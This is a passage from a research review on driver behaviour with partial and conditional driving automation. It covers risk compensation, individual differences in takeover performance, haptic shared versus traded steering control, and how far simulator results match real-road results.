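Most of the Level 2 findings can be explained without risk compensation. Freed attention can explain why drivers take on secondary tasks, comfort can explain why they drive more, and the set-speed control can explain much of the speeding. Drivers may also feel safer, but few of these studies measured that feeling separately from how much work the car had taken over.

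The best evidence that feeling safer can by itself increase risk taking comes from outside driving. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the tests. The helmet did not free any attention either, so freed attention cannot explain the result. However, laboratory scores are weak evidence of how people make decisions at 70 mph, and the Newfoundland drivers did not take more risks when they had real protection.

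Israeli police records provide some on-road support for risk compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* found that three safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets, but only where there were also parking tickets, which the researchers took as a sign of being prone to violations. If all drivers adjusted their behavior to maintain a target level of risk, the association should not be limited to this group. People with parking tickets may also drive more, which would give them more chances to be caught speeding.

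To distinguish risk compensation from freed attention, researchers would have to vary perceived safety and workload independently. They could lend volunteers identical cars with good automatic emergency braking, describe its benefits in detail to a random half, and have everyone leave Level 2 off on randomly chosen days. If the description alone led people to drive faster or follow more closely on days with Level 2 off, that would be risk compensation. If the description made no difference, but drivers did more secondary tasks whenever Level 2 was available, freed attention would be the better explanation.

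Level 2 could itself make drivers feel safer, so the researchers would also need to ask them about perceived risk during the drives. On a test track, they could hold workload constant by keeping ACC on and changing only its gap, as Rudin-Brown and Parker did with their two settings. Drivers who compensate for lower risk should look away more when the gap is longer, if they notice the difference.

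## Differences between drivers across the studies

In the Israeli police records, safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets only among drivers who also had parking tickets. Other findings may also depend on a minority of drivers, and an average across all drivers can hide the ones most likely to crash.

### How a few drivers shape an average

Suppose 100 drivers each encounter 1,000 silent failures, and 95 of them miss one each while the other five miss 50 each. The average is 3.45 misses per driver, which isn't typical of either group, and the five drivers account for 72% of all misses. Halving their misses would prevent 36% of the total, while halving everyone else's would prevent only 14%.

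Small samples can easily miss such drivers. If 5% of drivers are like those five, a study of ten people has a 60% chance of including none, and a study of 30 has a 21% chance.

In a small sample, one unusual driver can dominate the result. In the last two weeks of the Volvo trial, group C's share of ACC time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Reagan and colleagues found that one participant accounted for 87% of it. With lane centering off, this driver sometimes went more than 20 seconds at over 55 mph without holding the wheel, and occasionally steered with a leg.

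Coders were supposed to count leg steering as steering, but they could not always see it because the driver's clothes blended into the car's interior. Some of the "hands-free" time may therefore be miscoded leg steering. The hands-free time totaled only about 90 seconds in 8.2 hours of driving with ACC. The odds ratio for the increase was 2.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 70.3, so the data provide almost no information about how group C's other eight drivers changed.

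### Separating differences between drivers from changes within a driver

An average can also suggest a change that no driver made. In this invented example, automation has no effect on either driver's phone use:

| | Hours with system off | Time on phone | Hours with system on | Time on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 9 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Driver B | 1 | 25% | 9 | 25% |
| Both together | 10 | 7% | 10 | 23% |

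Phone use seems to triple with the system on, only because driver B does most of the automated driving. Researchers use mixed models to avoid this mistake. A simple one looks like this:

time on phone = (group average + driver's own difference) + (average effect + driver's own difference in effect) × automation + remaining variation

Automation is 1 when the system is on and 0 when it is off. The first bracket gives each driver a personal baseline, so the model does not count driver B's habits as an effect of automation. The second bracket lets the effect of automation vary between drivers. When a driver contributes little data, the model moves that driver's estimates towards the group average.

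Personal baselines do not always fully remove the effect of differences between drivers. Researchers can also add each driver's overall share of automated driving to the model, which separates how heavy users differ from light users from how the same driver changes when the system is on.

Researchers often do not estimate how much an effect varies between drivers, and the Utah team did not do so when it analyzed responses to the buzzer. Reagan and colleagues treated each participant as a repeated measure, which accounts for the similarity of observations from one person but estimates only an average effect for each group. Neither analysis can show whether most drivers changed a little or a few changed a lot.

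### Older and younger drivers

Reaction times in laboratory tasks generally lengthen with age, so researchers expected older drivers to take over more slowly. Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, found no difference. Their drivers had to avoid an obstacle in light, medium or heavy traffic, and half of them were holding a conversation at the time. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues lists the average takeover times:

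| Traffic | Younger, no task | Older, no task | Younger, conversation | Older, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 s | 2.41 s | 2.76 s | 2.62 s |
| Medium | 3.32 s | 3.41 s | 3.70 s | 3.25 s |
| Heavy | 3.52 s | 3.41 s | 3.66 s | 3.56 s |

Heavy traffic added almost a second in both age groups, far more than any difference between the groups. However, the older drivers braked more often and harder, and kept a higher time-to-collision (TTC). Their harder braking may reflect caution, since it left them further from the obstacle.

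Clark and Feng (2017), in *Age differences in the takeover of vehicle control*, also found that younger and older drivers responded equally fast in a simulated Level 3 car. The 17 younger drivers (average age 20) and 18 older drivers (average age 70) chose what to do while the car drove itself. Younger drivers mostly used an electronic device, while older drivers tended to talk. Because holding a device delays takeover, the older group's choice of activity may have hidden some slowing with age. A longer notice period shortened response times more for older drivers than for younger ones.

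Older drivers again tended to brake harder. Feng told Insurance Journal (2016) that this could cause traffic problems, but that both groups could take over safely and in time.

Other experiments did find that older drivers took over more slowly. In one by Li and colleagues (2018), which Liang and colleagues cite, drivers were reading and had plenty of time. Older drivers took 4.33 seconds on average and younger ones 3.61. That would fit a simple explanation that older people take longer when they have time but are as fast as younger people in an emergency.

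*Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) reports the experiment closest to Level 2, a simulator study of partial automation with 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) and 40 younger ones (37.2). When a hazard appeared, older drivers took longer to take over, accelerated or braked more sharply and strayed further in the lane. They were also less drowsy and spent less time looking at secondary tasks, but these advantages did not make up for the slower response.

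The choice of younger drivers may explain part of the disagreement. Clark and Feng's younger drivers were mostly around 20 and had little driving experience, which could offset their quick reactions. A group in its late thirties has both quick reactions and experience.

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-analyses which concluded that age explains only a small part of the variation in takeover performance. More than one experiment has found that older drivers brake harder, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that they take over more slowly.

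Road data on age are sparse. Antin and colleagues found that both younger drivers and drivers in their seventies drove faster with Level 2 on. The Utah team allowed for age in its analysis of heart rate and responses to the buzzer, and the data favoured a model with no effect of automation at any age. But all 71 drivers were under 65, and none faced a staged failure.

### Experience, gender and personality

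Experience is the only personal characteristic for which Schnebelen and colleagues found consistent results in earlier work. In several studies, people with more driving practice or more familiarity with driver assistance controlled the car better after taking over, but they did not take over any sooner. Experienced drivers may be better at choosing what to do.

Familiarity with automation can also make drivers less attentive before they need to take over. Reagan and colleagues cite a road experiment by Naujoks and colleagues (2016) in which drivers with ACC experience did more secondary tasks when using partial automation. The Volvo trial could not test this properly, because 22 of its 29 participants had never driven a car with ACC.

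Studies have found no consistent effect of gender on takeover. Schnebelen and colleagues cite one study in which men took over more slowly and another in which women did. A third found a difference only when the takeover request was a sound, and a fourth suggested that the difference reverses with age.

There is much less evidence on personality. A disposition to trust is a general tendency to rely on machines, rather than trust built up in a particular car. The Utah commuter study's nearest measure of it was how much trust 30 novices reported before their first drive, which did not reliably predict most of their later opinions. Sensation seeking, an appetite for new and intense experiences, might lead people to test a system's limits, but neither of the two large simulator experiments described next measured it.

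### Working memory and other abilities

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, such as the position of a car seen in the mirror a moment ago. Schnebelen and colleagues tested whether this and other abilities predict who avoids a crash. Their 113 drivers, aged 20 to 60, each took nine tests of thinking and attention and faced one critical takeover in a Level 3 simulator.

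The car drove at 110 km/h while the participant read a scrolling text for six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car. The driver had eight seconds to avoid it, but two faster vehicles were approaching in the other lane. After three seconds, the first of these was in the driver's blind spot. Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 crashed, most of them into the first overtaking vehicle.

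The best statistical model used five measures. In the table, the last column starts from the overall success rate of 56% and shows the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher:

| Measure | Change in odds of success | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a sequence of positions (spatial working memory) | +56% | 66% |
| Following a moving ball with a mouse | +42% | 64% |
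| Distance driven per year | +24% | 61% |
| Ignoring distracting arrows | −30% | 47% |
| Stopping a response already under way | −34% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the last two results mean that drivers with better self-control crashed more. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers ignored the road more effectively while reading and were slower to return their attention to it. The researchers did not record eye movements that could test this explanation.

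An earlier experiment partly supports the result on working memory. In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested 35 young and 35 elderly drivers. Those with better working memory kept the car steadier after a takeover, but only when they had no secondary task. When they had one, the ability to switch between tasks mattered instead. Peng and colleagues found no link with self-control.

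The two experiments agree less closely than they seem to. Peng and colleagues measured working memory with the N-back test, in which people compare each item with one shown a few steps earlier. Schnebelen and colleagues used both the N-back test and the one on positions, but their final model did not include the N-back test. Working memory is a promising predictor, but nobody has yet replicated the result with the same test and the same measure of success.

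The model classified 71% of the drivers correctly, compared with 56% if it had predicted success for everyone. It identified 50 of the 63 drivers who succeeded but only 30 of the 50 who crashed, so an insurer or carmaker using it for screening would have passed 20 drivers who crashed.

Even 71% is probably too optimistic. Schnebelen and colleagues compared 32,767 combinations of measures and kept the best, and some will do well by luck. They checked the best combination by shuffling its five measures 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well. But they did not repeat the search on shuffled data, so the check does not account for the luck in choosing the best combination. A new group of drivers would be a better test.

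### Patterns of looking away

Another approach is to sort drivers by what they do in the car. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, had 89 people write texts and search the internet on a central display while a simulated Level 3 car drove itself. They counted each driver's glances at the display in the minute before an emergency takeover and noted the longest time the driver looked away from the road. A clustering program then divided the drivers into three groups:

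| | Low-risk | Medium-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 33 | 36 | 20 |
| Average longest time looking away | 8.6 s | 20.8 s | 44.4 s |
| Share of the minute spent looking at the road | 13.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Average time to start braking | 1.63 s | 1.86 s | 2.31 s |

All three groups looked up and touched the wheel about equally fast. The high-risk drivers took 0.7 seconds longer than the low-risk drivers to decide to brake, so they travelled roughly 20 metres further before braking. Of the high-risk drivers, 45% crashed, compared with 15% of the low-risk drivers. Only two of the drivers who crashed hit the broken-down vehicle in their lane. The others steered into the traffic passing on the left, which suggests that they had not taken in the scene.

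The three groups are useful labels but probably not distinct types of people. A clustering program returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even when drivers vary continuously. Here the two glance measures lay close to a single curve (R² = 0.84), so the program mostly divided a continuous range into three parts.

Drivers also moved between groups. Zeeb and colleagues sorted them three times, after about 11, 19 and 26 minutes of automated driving. Between the first two sortings, 59% of drivers stayed in the same group, and between the last two, 67% did. About 37% would have stayed by chance. Looking away is thus partly a personal habit, at least over half an hour, but it also depends on the moment.

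Age, gender, annual mileage and experience with driver assistance did not differ reliably between the groups, so a carmaker could not have used them to identify the high-risk drivers. Drivers' gaze was a better indicator of risk, although 11 of the 20 high-risk drivers still avoided a collision. The experimenters had encouraged everyone to do the tasks, so the results do not show who would look away for 44 seconds in a Level 2 car.

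### Predicting a particular takeover

De Winter (2024) distinguishes predictions based on the driver's state just before a takeover from those based on lasting traits, such as manual driving style. The Leeds experiment on silent steering failures suggests a limit on how well traits can predict responses. Differences between people accounted for about 35% of the variation in responses, so no fixed trait could have explained more than that or correlated above about 0.59 with a single response.

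Measures of the driver's current state seem to predict takeover safety better. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a model that used pupil measurements to classify takeovers as safe or unsafe, with 82% accuracy. Another combined visual and physiological data and reached 84%. These figures are not directly comparable with their own 71%, because accuracy depends on how common bad takeovers are. If 80% of takeovers in an experiment are safe, a model that classifies every takeover as safe is right 80% of the time.

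It also matters whether researchers test a model on new drivers. Many experiments record several takeovers per driver, and a model trained on a driver's earlier takeovers may base its predictions on that person's habits instead of the signs of danger. Wang and Zhou avoided this problem by testing their braking model on new drivers, but the model describes an average response, and individual drivers may still brake by different rules.

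*Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses spare mental capacity and driver characteristics to predict takeover time, so that a car could give slower drivers an earlier takeover request. In a Level 2 car, such a prediction would be more useful for timing attention reminders, because the automation can fail without issuing a request.

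### Separating the owner from the brand

Differences between drivers also complicate comparisons between cars. Buyers choose their brand, and they differ in age, income, mileage and interest in technology before they first use the system. In the 2021 IIHS survey, for example, Super Cruise users were older than Autopilot users.

Suppose half of drivers under 40 and a tenth of older drivers text with the system on, whichever car they drive. If 80% of one brand's owners are under 40, 42% of its owners will text. If only 20% of another brand's owners are under 40, 18% will. The 24-point gap comes from the owners' ages, not the cars. Researchers can correct for age because they can ask about it, but they rarely have a good measure of enthusiasm for technology or tolerance of risk.

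Companies' own test records have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues (2019) of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Differences in the cars, the drivers or how each company recorded the time could all have contributed to this range.

In the Volvo trial, groups of drivers differed widely even though they drove the same two cars. In the first two weeks, the gap in secondary tasks between group C and the other two groups was as large as many gaps between brands. The groups also differed in software, training and recruitment, so this gap does not measure personality.

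The most direct solution is to have the same people drive several cars in random order, so that each driver is compared with themselves. Many of the 71 Utah novices drove more than one make, but only for about 20 minutes at a time. Researchers could also lend volunteers randomly chosen cars for several months to see whether habits diverge with use. Among owners, they could follow people who change brands, or compare the same drivers before and after a software update, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

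## Experiments on haptic shared control

Carmakers can decide what happens when a driver turns the wheel. In on-off automation, which researchers call traded control, either the car or the driver steers at any given moment. In haptic shared control, both steer together, with a motor applying the system's force to the wheel. A car can combine the two, for example by sharing the steering while adaptive cruise control handles the speed alone.

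Supporters of shared control hope that drivers who never stop steering will notice errors sooner and avoid the difficult return to manual control that follows on-off automation.

### How the forces combine

In the simplest design, the motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the system has calculated:

guidance torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual wheel angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N·m). If the stiffness is 0.1 N·m per degree, the target is 6° to the right and the driver holds the wheel straight, the motor applies 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 N·m. On a wheel 38 cm across, this feels like a weight of about 320 grams hanging from the rim.

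The driver's arms also behave somewhat like a spring, which the driver can stiffen by tensing the muscles. Ignoring the wheel's natural tendency to straighten, it settles where the two torques balance:

wheel angle = (system stiffness × system's target + driver's stiffness × driver's target) ÷ (system stiffness + driver's stiffness)

If the driver wants to go straight and resists with a stiffness of 0.3 N·m per degree, a system with a target of 6° has these effects:

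| System stiffness (N·m per degree) | Wheel settles at | Torque the driver must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5° | 0.45 N·m |
| 0.3 | 3.0° | 0.90 N·m |
| 0.9 | 4.5° | 1.35 N·m |

Designers have to choose between accurate steering and easy correction by the driver. A stiffer system stays closer to its target but is harder for the driver to resist. A weaker system is easy to override, but gusts of wind can push the car off course if the driver is not helping.

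### The first experiments

*Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005) describes an early test of this design. Eleven people steered a simulated car along a winding road at 15 mph with one hand on a motorised wheel. They had to follow the centre line except where obstacles stood on it. The system could not detect the obstacles, so it kept pulling the car towards them.

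The stiffness was only about 0.02 N·m per degree, and the torque could not exceed 0.82 N·m, so drivers could always overpower it. They drove with and without guidance under three conditions:

| Condition | Change in path error with guidance | Obstacles hit without guidance | Obstacles hit with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | −30% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Road visible only in one-second glimpses, on request | −41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
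| Identifying which of three speakers played a tone | −38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Path error covers only the stretches between obstacles. The increase in obstacles hit was statistically significant in the first two conditions but not in the third. Guidance also sped up responses to the tones by 18 milliseconds, too little to matter much on the road.

The second condition is the most relevant to Level 2. With guidance, drivers asked to see the road 29% less often. Griffiths and Gillespie count this as a benefit because following the path took less visual attention. But the drivers also hit more than three times as many obstacles, so looking at the road less is safe only if the system can detect what the driver misses.

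Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing control with haptics*, studied haptic guidance on a simulated road with mild curves. Drivers stayed closer to the lane centre with guidance than when they steered manually or took their hands off the wheel and let the system steer. According to *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on touch signals in automated cars, guidance also reduced how much drivers moved the wheel, but not necessarily how much force they used, because they sometimes pushed hard against the motor.

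*Buzz Buzz* also describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink (2011) in which guidance reduced collisions. When drivers had 1.4 seconds before reaching an obstacle, they hit it 15.2% of the time with guidance and 21.2% without. Guidance probably helps drivers when the system accounts for the obstacle and hinders them when it does not, as in the Griffiths and Gillespie experiment.

### Continuous guidance or a tolerance band

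Guidance can also stay off until the car strays too far from the lane centre. Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) compared this tolerance-band approach with continuous guidance in a simulator experiment (cited in De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*).

Thirty-two people drove for about seven minutes in each of five conditions, at a fixed 100 km/h. One band system applied torque only while the car was heading for a point more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre. Another started at the same threshold but guided the car back to within 0.1 metres of the centre. The strong version of continuous guidance applied twice as much torque as the normal one for the same error. Near the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without warning 1.5 seconds before a bend.

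| | Manual | Simple band | Band with return to centre | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre (m) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Greatest distance from lane centre (m) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Average torque from the driver (N·m) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Greatest distance after guidance stopped (m) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

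The band systems prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance did. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre on average, but drivers applied more torque, a sign that they were sometimes working against the system. They also steered less accurately when the guidance stopped. This aftereffect was brief, and it was clearest when the guidance had been strong.

Some drivers resisted the strong guidance, while others almost let go of the wheel. Under strong guidance, the car stayed an average of 0.14 metres from the centre with a driver and would have stayed within an average of 0.16 metres with nobody holding the wheel, so the driver added very little. Under normal guidance, letting go would have increased the average distance from 0.16 to 0.29 metres, so drivers had more reason to keep steering.

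Losing the strong guidance reduced safety. After it stopped, drivers' minimum time to crossing a lane line averaged 3.7 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds for manual drivers in the same bend. Petermeijer and colleagues thought the aftereffects were less dangerous than driving without guidance, since the minimum for manual driving averaged 2.4 seconds. But that minimum was taken over more than six minutes of driving, while the 3.7-second figure covers only 14 seconds.

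A weakness of band systems is that drivers might continue to rely on them after they switch off. Most drivers could not tell that the simple band system had switched off, because it was rarely active anyway. Drivers with continuous guidance usually noticed when it stopped.

### Guidance and speed

Most early experiments fixed the car's speed, so they could not show whether guidance leads people to drive faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) let 24 drivers choose their own speed in a simulator. The road was a single lane marked by cones, with 20 cm to spare on each side of the car. The researchers asked participants to drive normally and hit as few cones as possible.

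| | Manual | Continuous guidance | Continuous, fading out from 125 to 130 km/h | Tolerance band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

With continuous guidance, drivers went about 7 km/h faster but spent less than half as much time outside the cones. They used part of the benefit to drive faster, as risk compensation theory would predict, though the lighter workload could also explain the higher speed. A crash at that speed would involve about 15% more energy.

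This effect may be smaller on ordinary roads, where steering accuracy rarely limits speed. In the Boston trials, lane centering added almost nothing to the speeding associated with ACC. Melman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Mars and colleagues (2014) that found no reliable difference in speed between drivers with guidance and a separate group without it, although this design makes a modest difference harder to detect.

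The fading system prevented the increase even though 14 of the 24 drivers never went fast enough to lose any guidance. They had experienced the loss during practice, and Melman and colleagues think that expecting it was enough to slow them down. Drivers may also have treated 125 km/h as an unofficial speed limit. Both explanations suggest that a system can discourage speeding without continually intervening, provided drivers know how it works.

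### The debate over shared and traded control

De Winter and colleagues wrote an article based on a debate they had held in front of students for ten years, in which Abbink argued for shared control and de Winter argued for traded control.

Abbink argues that drivers should share control as long as they are responsible for correcting the automation at any moment. On-off automation works in aircraft because pilots, unlike drivers, have extensive training and usually have time to respond. A driver who shares the steering can feel what the system is about to do and correct it without switching it off. Abbink cites Flemisch and colleagues (2008), who simulated a silent failure just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those with on-off automation drove off it.

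De Winter replies that this was a rare failure at the worst possible moment. He considers the everyday benefits small. On Melman's narrow road, for example, guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre only from 8.7 to 7.4 cm. A computer could steer more accurately without a driver, and keeping people involved means they can still make mistakes.

His main evidence is an emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020). Based on its results, he estimates how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into danger in the other 1%:

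| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

These figures apply better to emergency systems than to Level 2. With automation alone, the experiment disconnected the steering wheel, so drivers could not correct an error the way they can in a Level 2 car. De Winter's 99% is also an assumption. When the automation failed to respond, as in a silent failure, there were more collisions with automation alone than with shared control. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often the automation is right when the driver is wrong, compared with the reverse.

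Abbink would leave emergency braking out of the debate because it acts only when a driver could no longer respond in time. De Winter objects that this excludes some of the most successful examples of traded control.

De Winter also doubts that shared control avoids the usual problems of automation. If the system starts a lane change that the driver does not want, the two will push against each other. When both steer the same way, the torque may be too weak to feel, and the driver may not know whether the system is on. Guidance could also weaken driving skills, since research on how people learn movements suggests that physical guidance does not help learning and may hinder it.

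*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) is more optimistic about learning and uses shared control to teach race driving in a simulator. Of its 48 participants, 37 had driven a race car or go-kart and 32 had taken part in shared-control tests before, so they were unusually well prepared to use the guidance.

Petermeijer, the third author, suggests that traded control suits structured roads, where the car can give plenty of notice before the driver has to take over, while shared control suits more complicated roads, where the system's limits are hard to predict. He adds that the hardest city traffic may require manual driving. The hypothesis is reasonable, but he drew the performance curves behind it from judgement rather than measurements.

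He also points out that there is little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged. The Volvo test-track experiment on holding the wheel supports his caution, although it tested hand contact rather than shared steering.

### Comparing both approaches directly

Few experiments have tested shared and traded control with the same underlying automation. De Winter and colleagues describe a test-track experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) in which the car steered close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took over and the automation switched off, while with shared control they corrected the path against some resistance. Drivers preferred shared control, although the test covered only this kind of conflict.

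Researchers from Cruden and Delft University of Technology compared the two approaches during Level 3 takeovers in a simulator. They report in *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021) that shared control improved safety and driving performance but that its guidance needed to adapt to the driver's intentions and the urgency of the situation.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested silent failures more directly. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 24 participants at Delft wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. On each of eight automated drives, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

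On four drives, the driver and the automation both acted on the wheel throughout. On the other four, the automation yielded control of the wheel when the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m, a third of the torque in the earlier example. It began to take back control once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

The more the driver's and the automation's torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also said that resistance to their steering made them feel less in control, while gentle guidance that matched what they wanted made them feel more in control. A low torque is therefore not enough if the system steers towards the wrong place.

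George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. The participants were young and came from the university community. They knew that the system could make dangerous mistakes and encountered one on every automated drive, so they were probably more alert than ordinary drivers. The automation followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, which may have caused more conflict than a better system would.

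### What owners say they would do

The IIHS survey of 1,260 owners also compared lane centering that stays on while the driver steers with lane centering that switches off. Mueller and colleagues showed owners videos of an empty road, a pickup with a trailer driving on the lane line, and a similar pickup that had been weaving in and out of its lane. For the two pickups, owners had to imagine letting the system overtake. These are the shares who said they would have no hands on the wheel:

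| | Empty road | Pickup on the lane line | Pickup that had been weaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (stays on) | 11% | 7% | 7% |
| Nissan/Infiniti (stays on) | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| General Motors (switches off) | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Tesla (switches off) | 7% | 8% | 9% |

Mueller and colleagues found that owners with systems that stay on were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the first pickup (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%) and 48% less likely beside the second (22% to 67%). These estimates allow for how often owners usually drove hands-free. About 5 in 100 owners with systems that stay on said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with 9 or 10 in 100 of the others. The groups did not differ reliably on the empty road.

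IIHS suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to switch the system back on afterwards. That is plausible, but most owners of all four brands thought their lane centering stayed on when they steered. Mueller and colleagues therefore propose that the design influences drivers without their awareness.

Differences between the brands' owners could also explain the result, since only two brands represent each design. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, based on the 2021 survey, reports that Nissan users were already less likely than Tesla and General Motors users to do things that took their hands off the wheel. A fixed difference in habits would not explain why a gap appeared only beside the pickups, but Ford accounts for most of the change among owners of systems that stay on, and its drop from 11% to 7% represents only about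 a dozen people.

Owners of systems that stay on were also 26% and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane when passing the two pickups. On the empty road they were 36% more likely to say so, although there was nothing to avoid. The design may encourage steering in general, or these owners may like to steer more.

All these answers are predictions people made while watching a video. Someone who knows a pickup is about to weave may say she would hold the wheel, but on a real trip she might be looking at her phone. Recording people in cars that differ only in how they respond to steering would avoid this problem and the differences between brands.

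*Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), the IIHS rating protocol, already favours systems that stay on, calling for lane centering that encourages drivers to share the steering. But staying on does not guarantee useful cooperation. Some systems resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them, so some carmakers make the resistance fall quickly as the driver continues to turn the wheel.

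Most owners may not want to steer more. Between 13% and 18% of each brand's owners preferred to be involved in steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle it. A system that requires constant steering might keep drivers more engaged, but many might switch it off.

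## How far simulators, test tracks, road studies and crash records agree

Every method in this field leaves some doubt about whether drivers would behave the same way on an ordinary trip. An owner who watches a video and says she would hold the wheel may not do so on the road, and simulators, closed tracks and borrowed cars full of cameras all differ from a normal commute. Researchers can check a method by repeating a test in a second setting or by comparing several records of the same event, but they have seldom done either with Level 2 automation.

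### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a particular measure if it produces the same numbers as real driving. It has relative validity if an effect points in the same direction as on real roads, even though the size differs. Suppose that reading a magazine before a takeover adds 1.5 seconds to takeover time in a simulator:

| On a real road, reading adds | Absolute validity | Relative validity |
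|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 s | No | Yes |
| Nothing | No | No |

An engineer deciding how early a car should issue a takeover request needs absolute validity, because an error of one second matters. Relative validity is enough for choosing between a tone and an icon.

Realistic simulator equipment does not guarantee that people will drive as they would on a road. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* distinguishes physical validity, which is how realistic the cab, controls and motion are, from behavioural validity, which is how realistically people drive.

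A simulator can also be valid for one manoeuvre and not for another. *Mind the Gap* compares driving in a simulator that runs CARLA, a traffic simulation program, with real traffic filmed by drones. When another vehicle cut in, drivers in the simulator braked realistically in 89% of cases. Planned manoeuvres matched real traffic poorly. Drivers tended to start them too early, and 26% of the time they did not perform them at all, largely because the simulator had a restricted field of view and no rear view. Such a simulator may be adequate for timing a braking response, but not for testing whether drivers check the next lane before they swerve.

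Researchers agree that driving simulators need validating but have no standard way to do it, according to *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). Finding no significant difference between simulator and road does not show that the two are equivalent. Suppose takeover times in a small study average 0.3 seconds longer in the simulator, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.1. The difference is not significant, but takeovers in the simulator could still be a full second too slow.

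To show equivalence, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would tolerate, say half a second, and show that the true difference very probably lies within that limit. Himmels and colleagues describe a BMW study that used Bayesian methods to test for equivalence. It compared drivers' trust in and acceptance of a Level 2 system between a simulator and a real test car, both on a country-road drive.

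### The same takeovers in a simulator and on a motorway

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) repeated the simulator experiment on unhurried takeovers, this time in real traffic. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 in England. A tablet beside the instrument panel prompted them to take control or hand it back, using the same prompts and intervals as in the simulator. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* gives the details.

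| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Taking control, longest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Handing control to the car, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Handing control to the car, longest | 23.88 s | 25.16 s |

Drivers typically took about 1.5 seconds longer to resume control in the simulator, so the simulator lacked absolute validity for this measure. A few people were very slow in both settings, which is good evidence that the simulator does not create the long tail of takeover times.

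The evidence for relative validity is weaker than it looks. Eriksson paired each motorway driver with a simulator driver of the same sex and similar age and experience. He then sorted each set of times from shortest to longest and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two lists. Sorting produces high correlations even when the pairs have nothing in common, as these invented times show:

| Pair | Simulator | Road |
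|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 5 s |
| B | 4 s | 8 s |
| C | 5 s | 2 s |
| D | 6 s | 3 s |
| E | 12 s | 3 s |

The correlation between the times as listed is −0.44, because people who were slow in the simulator were paired with fairly quick people on the road. Sorting each column separately raises the correlation to 0.98. The high figure in the motorway study therefore means that the two sets of times had similarly shaped distributions. It does not show that an effect found in the simulator would appear on the road.

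To test that, researchers need at least two conditions in both settings, but the motorway drivers had no reading task. The only comparison available in both settings is between taking control and handing it over. In the simulator, taking control was 0.36 seconds slower than handing it over, while on the motorway it was 0.10 seconds quicker. These differences are small, and the different ways of switching may explain them. Simulator drivers could switch only by pressing a button on a touch screen, whereas the Tesla drivers on the motorway could resume control by braking, steering or pushing a stalk.

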